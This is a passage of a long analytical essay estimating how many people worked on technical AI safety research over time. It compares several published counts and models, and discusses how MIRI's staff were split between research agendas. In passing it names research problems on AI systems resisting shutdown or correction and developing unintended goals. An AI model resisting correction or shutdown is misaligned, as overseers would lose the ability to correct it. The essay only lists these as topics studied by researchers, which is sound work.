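Leech's case for including academics depends on two overlaps. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes present systems safer, and some research on the safety of present systems will also help with advanced ones. Robustness is an example of the first. Fixing a system that fails when its input is slightly noisy improves both its safety and its performance, whatever the researcher intended. Transparency, which means giving people more direct access to what a system has learned, may be an example of both. Transparency research was already very popular in academia, and 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI that Evan Hubinger had recently summarised used transparency as a core mechanism.

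The second overlap is more controversial. Leech assumed only that some work on current systems would carry over. He thought Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and several others gave this view a lot of weight, but he inferred this from their public statements and choice of work, without asking them. He also pointed to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment or artificial general intelligence.

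His model starts from a rough estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He multiplied this by SR, the share of their work that is relevant to the safety of advanced AI:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that is on capabilities.
- S is the share that is on short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
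- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The first term is capabilities work that passes through both overlaps. The second is short-term safety work, which only has to pass through one.

For an example with invented values, suppose that 80% of academic AI work is on capabilities, 2% is on short-term safety, and the rest is on neither. Suppose also that both overlaps are 10%. Then:

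SR = (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01

One per cent of the field is 840 to 1,030 researchers, about ten times as many as on Mindermann's full list, which includes part-timers, and more than the raw total Leech took from AI Watch. Four fifths of them come from the first term, so most of these extra researchers would probably say they work on making AI more capable.

Strictly, the result is an amount of work, because SR is a share of work. The 840 could be 840 people working full-time on something relevant, or 8,400 who each spend a tenth of their time on it. A count of the people doing adjacent work could therefore be much larger than the model's output and harder to compare with a list of named researchers.

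### The relevance share and the 80% discount

For the sake of argument, Leech assumed that an hour of adjacent research was 80% less effective than an hour of dedicated research, a discount he considered very high. At that rate, the 840 to 1,030 academics in the example count as 168 to 206 dedicated researchers, which is still more than the roughly 110 in Larks's review.

The formula is equivalent to SR = SL × (C × CS + S), so SR is proportional to SL, the second overlap. The results below change only SL and keep the other invented values.

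| SL | SR | Academic researchers | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 84 to 103 | 17 to 21 |
| 10% | 1% | 840 to 1,030 | 168 to 206 |
| 30% | 3% | 2,520 to 3,090 | 504 to 618 |

The uncertainty about the number of academics hardly matters by comparison, since the upper figure is only 23% above the lower one. Leech accepted that the relevant share would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate kinds of problem. Nobody has measured SL, and measuring it would be hard before anyone knows how to make advanced AI safe.

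Leech called his model conservative, and in several respects it was. He left out other academic disciplines and industry, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. He also ignored the advantages of universities, such as having more senior researchers to train junior ones. But these omissions make his estimate a lower bound only if the relevance share and the discount, the two numbers his critics doubted, are also cautious.

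Most of the extra people would be on the machine learning side, because Leech drew his examples of relevant research areas from machine learning, robotics and game theory. Academics had also done some work in the style of agent foundations. Leech listed AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and Gödel machines (2003), hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove that the change is an improvement. But this was a small part of academic AI. If 20 people in a dedicated field of 100 work on agent foundations, adding 840 academics who all work on machine learning reduces that share from 20% to about 2%. Adding the discounted figure of 168 instead reduces it to about 7%.

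### Objections in the comments

Buck Shlegeris, who had joined MIRI by 2018, gave Leech's comparison of the two groups about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought it more likely that the discount should be larger, because alignment probably requires focused attention and people with other goals will rarely help with the core problems. He estimated that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

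That estimate implies a discount of about 95% on academics' work. If 110 dedicated researchers produce 70% of the value, everyone else produces as much as 47 dedicated researchers would (110 × 30 ÷ 70). Spread over 840 to 1,030 academics, that is about 5% of what a dedicated researcher produces for each academic. With Leech's 80% discount, the dedicated group would produce only 35% to 40% of the value.

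The two men might disagree about how much academic work is relevant rather than about the discount, though. If only 0.25% of academic AI work is relevant, an 80% discount gives almost exactly Shlegeris's 70%. A few useful academics and many nearly useless ones could produce the same total value, so an estimate of that total doesn't help in deciding how many academics to count.

Shlegeris also questioned whether Leech's examples fit his claim about the two groups' productivity. Leech had found nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, but said that two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone seemed more significant: Eric Drexler's work on AI services, and the research on systems that develop goals of their own in training. Leech replied that he had only happened across the nine, and that there were probably many more if even he, with a shallow knowledge of AI, could think of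 that many. This reply is weak, because a more thorough search might also turn up more work from the dedicated field.

Another commenter agreed with Shlegeris and added that adjacent research exists for almost any problem, as Benjamin Todd had also pointed out. The commenter wrote that it would be strange to deny that animal welfare is neglected on the grounds that a huge academic field studies animals. This is a good objection to using Leech's estimate to rank AI safety below other causes. It is a weaker objection to the estimate itself, since biologists may well contribute to animal welfare even if nobody counts them when comparing causes.

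A commenter called Vojta, most likely the Vojta Kovařík whom Leech thanks in the post, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know about the risk. He could imagine a loss of only 10%, but a loss of 98% wouldn't have surprised him much. With those losses, 840 academics would be equivalent to 756 or 17 dedicated researchers. He thought even the larger loss was a reason to interest academics in the problem, because their work would then become far more useful.

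Another commenter objected that nearly all dedicated work advances safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream research is neutral or advances capabilities more. The commenter also doubted the value of formal verification, because nobody can yet write a precise specification of "doesn't manipulate us" to check a program against. On this view, the verification researchers whom Farquhar left out would mostly have little to contribute.

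Leech originally wrote that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine learning agenda, which was MIRI's plan when it announced the agenda. A commenter called Max thought that MIRI had done little of this work because the main researchers had left, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI confirmed this. MIRI's researchers still returned to these problems from time to time, but mostly hadn't found them tractable enough to concentrate on. Leech added a note to his post. The correction affects the count of dedicated researchers, because dividing MIRI's staff equally between its two agendas, based on the 2016 announcement, would overstate how many worked on the machine learning agenda.

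Leech was highly confident that academics made a notable contribution, but from the start he had low confidence in his particular estimates and told readers not to trust the averages that the models produced. His range for the academic contribution was "vast", although its lower end stayed just above zero. When Shlegeris suggested that some parts of the problem might benefit less from indirect work, Leech agreed that it would be good to separate them, but said the model already had enough adjustable parts to make him nervous. He later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". Benjamin Hilton nevertheless adapted the model for 80,000 Hours' estimate of 2023.

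### Counting by value

Leech agreed with Shlegeris that weighting people by the value of their work would be better than a headcount, which he had used because it was easier. He asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment that he could use, and later said that any proxy for real productivity would make his model much more useful.

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* contains one attempt at such weights, a table of scores it describes as "entirely subjective". Agent foundations gets 3 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. Out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns how systems behave on data unlike their training data, gets 1. If these scores were weights for individual researchers, 300 people working on robustness and 20 on agent foundations would count as 300 and 60, and the ratio would fall from 15:1 to 5:1. However, the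 scores are for whole areas and may not be a good guide to what one person achieves.

The weights also depend on beliefs that divided the field. Someone who thinks only a deeper theory of intelligence can make advanced AI safe would give most machine learning work a weight near zero, while someone who expects advanced AI to come from present techniques might do the opposite. Leech listed both beliefs among the things readers should adjust for themselves. Value is therefore a poor basis for a historical count, because two people can agree on every name in a list and still disagree about which agenda was larger.

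A single weighted total can also hide a shortage of people in one part of the field. One commenter distinguished between parts that can replace each other and parts that are all necessary. Debate can stand in for amplification, for example, so it may not matter if few people work on one of them. Robustness can't replace alignment, because a system may perform reliably while pursuing the wrong goal. A thousand more robustness researchers would make the field look well staffed even if hardly anyone worked on alignment.

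### Whether adjacent academics belong in the count

Most compilers chose whom to include by motive or employer. Leech instead included any work that would help, which has the advantage of capturing useful results whatever the reason for them. But applying his rule to a list of names requires deciding which results will matter for systems that do not exist yet, and Leech never produced such a list for academia. He applied a percentage to a total of 84,000 to 103,000 people. For a headcount, it is better to report the adjacent academics separately, with the share assumed to be relevant next to the number.

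Adding academic researchers to the dedicated researchers can also count some effort twice. One commenter cited the academics who won Future of Life Institute grants in 2015 as examples of people outside effective altruism whose research might be relevant. Farquhar had already classed 20 of their projects as technical AI safety. Adding his grantees to Leech's academic total would count them once by name and again as part of the percentage.

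80,000 Hours' framework has a similar problem. Adding 840 to 1,030 academics to a field of 110 would lower its neglectedness score by about two points, or by 0.8 to 0.9 after Leech's discount. But the framework already allows for indirect effort in its solvability score, so anyone who includes the academics in the headcount has to remove that allowance to avoid counting their work twice.

The decision would matter more if academia came to do most of the work, as Leech thought it eventually might. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a later forum post, similarly predicted that safety research would grow faster in academia than at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the opposite shift, with companies and well-funded non-profits doing more and more of the work to make AI models safe.

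A count that leaves out adjacent research should still include some academics without ties to the known groups. Leech had several times met academics who were interested in the alignment of advanced AI but had given no public sign of it, perhaps because they worried about seeming strange to their colleagues. Those who did research on it count as dedicated researchers, but someone compiling a list from staff pages, forum posts or grant records could not have found them.

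## Reconstructing earlier years from the counts of 2022 and 2025

Nobody who counted safety researchers before 2021 published a figure for each group in the field. McAleese did so in September 2022. He also noted when each group had started, which let him estimate the field's size in earlier years. Such a back-projection depends on the later count and on the assumed pattern of growth leading up to it, and McAleese changed both when he repeated the exercise in 2025.

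### The table of September 2022

To measure research capacity, McAleese counted full-time equivalents and included engineers and analysts as well as scientists. He used staff pages where he could, then information from people who worked at the organisations, then author lists, and finally LinkedIn. For DeepMind he counted distinct authors across the papers that the company had tagged as safety research. For OpenAI he chose the safety papers himself, so both figures have the weaknesses of author lists.

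| Group | Technical researchers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 |
| CHAI | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| MIRI | 10 | 5–20 |
| FHI | 10 | 5–30 |
| 14 groups of 10 or fewer | 85 | 44–138 |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the lower limits to the sum of the upper limits. McAleese meant each group's limits to have a 95% chance of containing the true number, but the summed limits would have the same chance only if he had made the same kind of error about every group. If the errors were unrelated, the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. It should probably be somewhat wider than that, because a stricter definition of safety research would lower the counts in most rows at once.

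About a quarter of the 277 people (69) worked at nine groups that started in 2021 or 2022. One of these was Anthropic, an AI company whose founders came from OpenAI. Some of the 69 had worked on safety elsewhere in earlier years, but the table doesn't show where.

### What readers corrected

McAleese revised the table several times in the week after he published it. The first version had a row for people who posted on the Alignment Forum. A reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that most of them were not independent and were already counted under their employers. Kwa looked through the year's top posts, found some by Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI and others at DeepMind and Conjecture, and concluded that McAleese had counted four or five of these people twice.

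McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so and removed those who worked at a listed organisation, to avoid counting them twice. This left about 80 people in the "Other" row, including independent researchers, master's and doctoral students working on safety, and participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

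The "Other" row is also where a headcount is most likely to be mistaken for full-time work. McAleese fitted a formula to the forum's posts that puts the number of people with X posts at 80 ÷ X^2.3. Summing over X gives about 115 authors in six months, 80 of whom posted only once. Some of those 80 may have worked on safety full time, but others were probably students with courses to attend. If half the people in the row worked full time and the rest worked a quarter of the time, the row would count as 50 FTE and the total would fall to 247.

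CHAI was hard to count for a similar reason. McAleese had put its number at 30, but one reader thought that about six people there did recognisable alignment research. McAleese then found 40 names on CHAI's website, but 21 were graduate students and 11 were interns. He lowered his estimate to 25, with a range of 5 to 50. He also cut his estimate for MIRI from 15 to 10 after finding one leader and nine research staff on its website.

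He made these changes only in the main table. A second table, which he used to estimate past growth, still lists 30 people at CHAI, 15 at MIRI and 50 on the Alignment Forum. It also leaves out GoodAI (10 people in the main table) and three smaller groups.

### Each group's line from zero

To estimate past years, McAleese assumed that each group grew in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its size in 2022:

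researchers in year t = size in 2022 × (t − founding year) ÷ (2022 − founding year)

McAleese dated DeepMind to 2012 and put its 2022 count at 20 researchers. For 2018, the formula gives 20 × 6 ÷ 10 = 12. He showed the combined result only as a graph, but anyone can recalculate it from the growth table.

| Group | Founding year used | Size in 2022 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 15 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
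| FHI | 2005 | 10 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| DeepMind | 2012 | 20 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| CHAI | 2016 | 30 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 20 | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 2016 | 8 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| David Krueger's group | 2016 | 7 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Alignment Forum authors | 2018 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Total | | 160 | 25 | 54 | 107 |

The remaining groups all started in 2020 or later, so they add nothing to these years.

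The total for 2018 is about 54 people, or 41 without MIRI. Mindermann counted 37 people with a safety focus in September of that year, also without MIRI. The formula gives 10 people at CHAI, which is within Filan's estimate of 8 to 11, and 12.3 at MIRI, which probably had 12 or 13 research staff at the time.

The match with Mindermann's total of 37 is weaker evidence than it looks. The back-projection for 2018 includes two university groups but nobody at Google Brain, at other universities or working independently, whereas his total should include anyone he knew of in those categories. If his total was right, the formula must overcount people at the groups it covers by about as many as it leaves out elsewhere.

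Using McAleese's corrected figures does not improve the result. With 25 people at CHAI and 10 at MIRI in 2022, the estimated total for 2018 falls to 48. The estimate for CHAI becomes 8.3 people, which is still within Filan's range, but the estimate for MIRI drops to 8.2, well below its staff at the time. The outdated figure gives a closer estimate for MIRI because MIRI had been larger before 2022.

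McAleese gave no range for past years, but the ranges in his main table can be scaled down to estimate them. DeepMind's 5 to 60 researchers in 2022 become 3 to 36 in 2018. Scaling the range for every group that existed by then and adding up the limits gives a total between 17 and 115. Mindermann's main group of 45 to 50, including MIRI, falls well within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any other estimate from the time would too.

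### Where a straight line fails

Farquhar's staff figures for the end of 2016 can be used to check the formula for individual groups. He put DeepMind at 3 to 4 FTE and MIRI at 7 research fellows, while the formula gives 8 and 10.9, or about 19 people in total instead of 10 or 11.

The figure for DeepMind is too high because the line starts when the company did, not when its safety team did. It adds two safety researchers every year from 2012, but Farquhar reported that most of the team had only just joined by the end of 2016. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a company starts in 2012, hires its first safety researchers after 2017, and then adds four a year until it has 20 in 2022. The line gives 10 researchers in 2017, when the company has none, and 16 in 2020, when it has 12. It is too high in every year between the first and the last, and the error is largest just before hiring begins.

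A better way to estimate the size of DeepMind's team in 2018 would be to start from Farquhar's figure of 3.5 researchers in 2016. If the team grew by the same number of people each year to reach 20 in 2022, it had 9 in 2018. If it grew by the same percentage each year, it had about 6. Both estimates are well below the 12 in the table, but there is no independent count for 2018 to show which is closer.

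FHI probably has the same problem. The formula gives it more than five technical researchers in 2014, but Farquhar says it did only a limited amount of technical work then.

MIRI's size rose and then fell, so a straight line from zero cannot match it. Its research team had 7 fellows in 2016, was planned to reach 20 by February 2020, and had 10 people when McAleese counted it. The formula adds two-thirds of a person each year, so its estimate is too high for 2016, about right for 2018 and too low for 2020.

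Other errors also make the later years too low. Dario Amodei and others worked at OpenAI in 2020 and left to start Anthropic in 2021. They were not among the 20 people counted at OpenAI in 2022, so its estimate for 2020 omits them, and Anthropic's estimates start too late to include them. The non-profit Ought has no row. The count of forum authors starts at zero in 2018, when the forum opened, although people had worked independently before then. Most of the university researchers with Future of Life Institute grants are also missing.

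Founding dates are uncertain even for some groups that do appear. McAleese called the founding years for Steinhardt, Krueger and Sam Bowman, another academic, "rough guesses" and thought they hardly affected his model. They have little effect on the trend since 2000, but more on the total for a single early year. If Steinhardt's and Krueger's groups had started in 2019 instead of 2016, the total for 2018 would fall from 54 to 49.

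McAleese also fitted a smooth curve to his results and found growth of about 28% a year since 2000. This is not a measured rate, and using it to estimate earlier years would be a mistake because the result depends on the starting figure. The curve passes through about 200 researchers in 2022, which implies 75 in 2018, while starting from the 277 in the main table gives 103. The group-by-group calculation, also based on his post, gives 54 for the same year.

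### Hilton's three estimates

In January 2023, 80,000 Hours published Hilton's new estimate of how many people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He calculated the number doing technical work in three ways, each with a 90% range.

| Method | Mean technical FTE | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and researchers recorded in AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 |
| Leech's model, adapted | 580 | 125–1,848 |
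| McAleese's table, slightly reclassified | 267 | 110–552 |

For the first, he judged how many people at each organisation in AI Watch worked directly on the problem, using the total staff listed, the staff listed for 2022 and the number of researchers. Gaps and duplicates in Rice's records could therefore make the result too high or too low.

The second estimate is the highest because it includes academics outside the dedicated field. Hilton adjusted Leech's figures for the relevant share of academic computer science to fit a narrower definition, which excluded indirect work, and added an estimate for other disciplines. This method still has by far the widest range because the result depends heavily on the relevant share.

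Hilton combined the three by taking their geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the cube root:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

An ordinary average would give 348, because the highest figure affects it more. Without the academic method, the geometric mean of the other two is 229, so including academia raised the technical total by about a third. Hilton used the same approach for governance and strategy and reported around 400 people in all, three-quarters of them technical.

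His third method uses McAleese's table, so it is not an independent check on McAleese. The three also differ in whom they count. Hilton meant to leave out people still training for a career in the field, while McAleese's "Other" row included participants in training programmes. Hilton reclassified some of McAleese's organisations but reduced the technical total only from 277 to 267, so many of these trainees may still be in his total.

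The estimate replaced an earlier one of 300 people, which 80,000 Hours had shown until 19 December 2022. Two-thirds of those, or about 200, were technical. The revision raised the technical figure by half, which Hilton attributed to a better estimate and not a notable change in the number of researchers. He had spent three or four hours on the first version and about two days on the second. Plotting the two figures as separate observations would wrongly suggest rapid growth.

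Hilton did not project his figures back, but the result would depend heavily on the starting count. In McAleese's growth table, the field in 2018 was about 23% of its size in 2022. Applying that percentage to Hilton's three means gives 44, 131 and 60 researchers for 2018. The 131 makes little sense, because academic computer science was already a large field in 2018 and had not grown from zero like the new safety groups. A count that includes academics needs its own figures for each earlier year.

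### The update of 2025

McAleese repeated his count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The new table of technical organisations has 70 entries totalling 629 FTE. Without three groups that had closed by then, the total is 604, which he rounded to 600. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each group's publications, and settled on what he called "an intuitive guess".

He also stopped assuming that each group grew, and gave it its latest size in every year since it started. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers every year from 2010, when the company began, to 2025, and the total can rise only when a new organisation appears.

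The next table compares the two approaches. Its middle column applies the old straight-line method to the new table, ending every line in 2025, even those for MIRI and FHI, whose technical work McAleese marked as ending in 2024.

| Year | 2022 table, straight line | 2025 table, straight line | 2025 table, constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22 | 22 | 56 |
| 2016 | 25 | 25 | 108 |
| 2017 | 40 | 34 | 110 |
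| 2018 | 54 | 44 | 134 |
| 2019 | 80 | 57 | 134 |
| 2020 | 107 | 70 | 154 |

The constant-size figures are implausible for these years. They nearly double in 2016 because five entries start that year at full size, including 15 people each at OpenAI and in Krueger's group. They then stay almost flat until 2018. Farquhar's figure for OpenAI at the end of 2016 was probably 1.5 FTE. By his count, the 2016 figure for DeepMind alone is at least 26 people too high.

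A reader who had been around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his estimate of about 50 for that year was too high, and attributed the error to assuming that organisations stayed the same size. He suggested it would be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly. He later described his 2022 model in the same way, although the original post has each group starting from zero. Starting from one would add only about four people to the total for 2018.

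Another reader noticed that McAleese's second post gave higher figures for past years than his first, such as more than 100 researchers in 2016 instead of fewer than 50. The reader wondered whether McAleese kept discovering people who had worked in the field for years, in which case he might still be missing a third to a half of it. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed the model. The comparison above shows that the change of model accounts for the entire increase before 2021. Under the old assumption, the new table has no more people than the old one in any of these years, and 37 fewer in 2020.

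Most of that gap comes from independent researchers. The 2022 growth table had a row for forum authors, which adds 25 people in 2020, and the new table has only a few entries for individuals in its place. The new entries for earlier years, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20 people from 2018, do not make up for this. The new table also lists 10 people at CHAI instead of 30. That agrees with Filan's estimate if CHAI had stayed the same size since 2018, but the straight-line method then gives it only two people in 2018.

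McAleese checked his old model by extending it to 2025. It predicted 484 researchers, about 20% fewer than his new count of 604. This is a reasonable test of the forecast, although the new count is itself an estimate, but it doesn't test the model's values for earlier years. Three-quarters of the people in the 2025 table worked at organisations that started after 2020, so the forecast could be nearly right even if the model was badly wrong about 2016.

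### A count from 2026

The newest figures cover only the largest companies. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, had identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. This was a little over 3% of the companies' estimated 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles after the companies declined to give their own numbers.

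*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only 85 technical researchers at the first three of these companies. Hiring may explain part of the difference, but the rules for whom to include probably explain more. Glass.ai also counted people who kept systems secure or protected users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding faults. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic objected that safety work was spread across its main teams and that 119 was far too low.

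The figure of 373 can't be projected back to the years before 2021, because it doesn't include start dates and many of the jobs it covers are outside technical AI safety as the earlier compilers understood it. Drawing a straight line from it back to each company's founding would repeat the DeepMind error on a larger scale, because the companies have hired so many people since.

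## How many worked on machine learning and how many on agent foundations

Nobody who estimated the size of the whole field before 2021 published a breakdown by research agenda. The table below compares the main counts for those years and shows how far each can be split by agenda.

| Period | Who counted | Unit | Who was included | Total | Possible split by agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | Farquhar | fellows at MIRI, FTE elsewhere | MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain | 10.5–14 | MIRI against the companies |
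| 2017 | Wiblin | people | anyone working on how to make AI safe | fewer than 100 | none |
| 2017 | Todd, from memory | people | researchers in safety groups | about 30 | none |
| September 2018 | Mindermann | people | safety focus, mostly at PhD level, plus MIRI | 45–50, and 38 part-time | MIRI against everyone else |
| 2018 or 2020 | Vox | people | full-time, technical | about 50 | none |
| 2019 | Leech, from Larks's review | people | authors that year | about 110 | only by reading the papers |
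| Late 2018 to July 2020 | Leech, from the Alignment Forum | people | anyone who had posted | 94, of whom 37 full-time | only by reading the posts |
| 2018 and 2020 | McAleese, projecting back | FTE | groups in his 2022 table | 54 and 107 | by group |
| No fixed date | Rice | people | names attached to an agenda | 21 | 4 agent foundations, 15 machine learning, 2 conceptual |

Only Rice listed which researchers worked on which agendas, and that list is short and undated. The other counts are usually split with a rough rule, which treats everyone at MIRI as working on agent foundations and everyone else as working on machine learning. The rule is convenient because Farquhar and Mindermann both counted MIRI separately, but some of MIRI's staff studied machine learning, and some researchers elsewhere did theoretical work that had little to do with it.

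### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI (2016) announced a second research programme in May 2016, led by Jessica Taylor, to study what would happen if techniques like those of then-current machine learning produced general AI. In July, MIRI said the new agenda would help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and descended directly from those techniques. The agent foundations agenda relied less on assumptions about when or how advanced AI would appear. In its fundraising case that year, MIRI was still fairly pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without methods that had a firmer theoretical basis.

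*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight problems, one of which is how a system can detect that its training data are ambiguous. MIRI gave the example of a classifier that learns to recognise tanks from photographs in which every tank appears on a cloudy day and every scene without a tank is sunny. The rules "there is a tank" and "it is cloudy" both fit these data, but they give different answers for a tank in sunshine. The classifier should detect this ambiguity and ask its designers which rule they meant.

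Another problem is how to supervise a system whose work is hard to judge. Someone training a system to write original stories can't tell from a story alone whether the system plagiarised it, so the system should also produce a report that helps the person check. A third problem is how to get a system to make only ordinary examples of a concept. A system that has seen 100 burritos and has to make more might make tiny ones, because they are cheaper and still count as burritos.

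The other five problems were:

- imitating people safely;
- pursuing goals about the world rather than about sensor readings;
- limiting side effects;
- stopping once a goal has been achieved well enough;
- removing any incentive to gather resources or resist being switched off.

The researchers studied machine learning systems, but their methods were closer to those of agent foundations. MIRI (2016) wrote in August that the aim was to develop "formal models and theoretical tools". Sorting people only by method could therefore leave everyone at MIRI under theory. It makes more sense to count this agenda as machine learning, because its results would be useful mainly if advanced AI turned out to be a machine learning system.

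Topics don't reliably separate machine learning work from agent foundations work, because most of the new work was on error tolerance and specifying values, and Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda already had sections on both.

### What "about half" meant

Leech's statement that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on machine learning goes back to three slightly different announcements from that year. In May, MIRI said that half its team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend the bulk of their time on its new machine learning agenda for at least a year. That implies a team of six. If "the bulk" meant 80%, the agenda would get the equivalent of 2.4 full-time people, or 40% of the team's time. In July, MIRI put the share at about half of its time, and in August at about half of its research effort. All three were plans, and MIRI announced the last only three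 months after launching the agenda.

In the August update, MIRI also said it expected Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey to work on the machine learning problems. It named Benya and Kaya Fallenstein, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen for the main topics of agent foundations. These lists of five and six people don't show how MIRI's own staff was divided, because several of the people weren't on staff. Armstrong worked at FHI, Demski was finishing his doctorate, and Carey would not start until September. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares planned to divide their time between research and writing.

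The agenda progressed slowly at first. Each year, Soares scored progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives his scores for 2016 as 1 for error tolerance and 2 for value specification. He had predicted 3 for both. Logical uncertainty, a central topic of agent foundations, was scored jointly with a related area and received a 5. The scores reflect the largest result in each area rather than the hours spent, so a low score doesn't show that few people worked on that area.

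Taylor's own work is better evidence. By April 2017 she was working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on whether an idealised method of prediction could give rise to parts with goals of their own, which MIRI considered closest to a topic in agent foundations. According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), she had also written up the main reasons for MIRI's research on highly reliable agents, the core of agent foundations. She was therefore spending at least some of her time on the older agenda before the first year was over.

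MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that Taylor and LaVictoire had since left and that Demski, Benson-Tilsen, Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff had joined as full-time researchers. MIRI had listed Demski and Benson-Tilsen under agent foundations the year before. In its review of 2017, MIRI wrote that the researchers on the machine learning agenda had moved on to other projects, and that this caused the largest gap between its planned and actual spending that year. MIRI still held one workshop on the machine learning agenda in 2017.

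If half of MIRI's research was on machine learning from May 2016 to June 2017, and almost none in the three years after that, the average over Leech's period is far below a half:

14 months × ½ = 7 months' worth of research out of 50, or 14%

Measured in working time the share is smaller still, because MIRI had far more researchers in the later years.

MIRI also changed its labels. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) presented Garrabrant's division of its recent agent foundations work into four categories, and put most of the machine learning agenda into "robust delegation", the problem of how an agent can trust another to act for it. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) puts ontological crises, in which a system's picture of the world changes so much that its goals no longer fit, under embedded world-models. In 2016 MIRI had linked a very similar problem to the machine learning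 agenda. Someone who sorted the staff by MIRI's headings could therefore find a machine learning group in 2016 and none in 2018, even though people still returned to some of the same problems.

Larks thought MIRI's move towards machine learning was a mistake when MIRI announced it. In *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, he concluded from MIRI's publications that the change had been smaller than he expected and that most of the work was still on agent foundations. But MIRI was by then keeping many results private, so he could judge only the work it had published.

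### MIRI's new research in 2018

MIRI had meanwhile started a different kind of research that involved much more programming. MIRI's account of this work from late 2018 suggests that its engineers should not count on the machine learning side, although in April 2017 MIRI was looking for software engineers to test safety ideas "related to machine learning".

Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI's new work involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which most modern machine learning uses to adjust a system in many small steps that reduce its error. He expected that an advanced system built on principles like those in use at the time would be too opaque to align, and said that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with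 close ties to mathematical logic.

This research doesn't fit the definition of ML-based safety, because it was about a possible replacement for machine learning. It doesn't fit a strict definition of agent foundations either, because it included experiments. Soares saw it as continuous with agent foundations and thought that anyone who found the older theory unexciting would probably feel the same about the new work. It is reasonable to count these staff under agent foundations or in a third category, but it would be a mistake to count them under machine learning because they wrote code.

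The choice affects how a good part of the team is counted. Four of the roughly 12 research staff in September 2018 were software engineers. MIRI was also hiring for agent foundations, but much more slowly (MIRI 2018). The new directions came from ideas of Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, so some of the senior researchers were probably working on them too. If all three were among the 12 and had moved entirely to the new directions, only five people would have been left on agent foundations in the strict sense. That is an extreme case, since Soares said MIRI was pursuing the two kinds of research in parallel.

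By the end of 2019, at least one MIRI staff member was working on machine learning again. MIRI (2019) reported that Evan Hubinger would continue to study how a system trained by Paul Christiano's amplification method might develop the wrong goals. Hubinger was one of 19 research staff, so counting him makes little difference to the total.

### Theorists outside MIRI

Under the shortcut, everyone at FHI who did technical work counts as a machine learning researcher. FHI (2017) described its AI safety research as the study of computer science techniques for building safer systems. But FHI also employed Eric Drexler and Armstrong, whose conceptual work fits neither category well. Armstrong is especially hard to classify because MIRI also named him on its machine learning agenda.

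Researchers at CHAI are harder to classify, because one of CHAI's main topics, the theory of assistance, could count as either machine learning or agent foundations. In this theory, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Training a robot to play such a game is machine learning, but proving what a perfectly rational robot would do in it is closer to agent foundations, because the proofs have much in common with decision theory.

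People with ties to MIRI worked on the same problem. MIRI listed a paper by Carey, on when a robot in this kind of game might resist correction, among the year's notable work on robust delegation. Under the shortcut, his paper counts as agent foundations, while a similar paper from CHAI counts as machine learning. Most of CHAI's researchers probably belong on the machine learning side, since they studied systems that learn, but a few may have written almost only theory.

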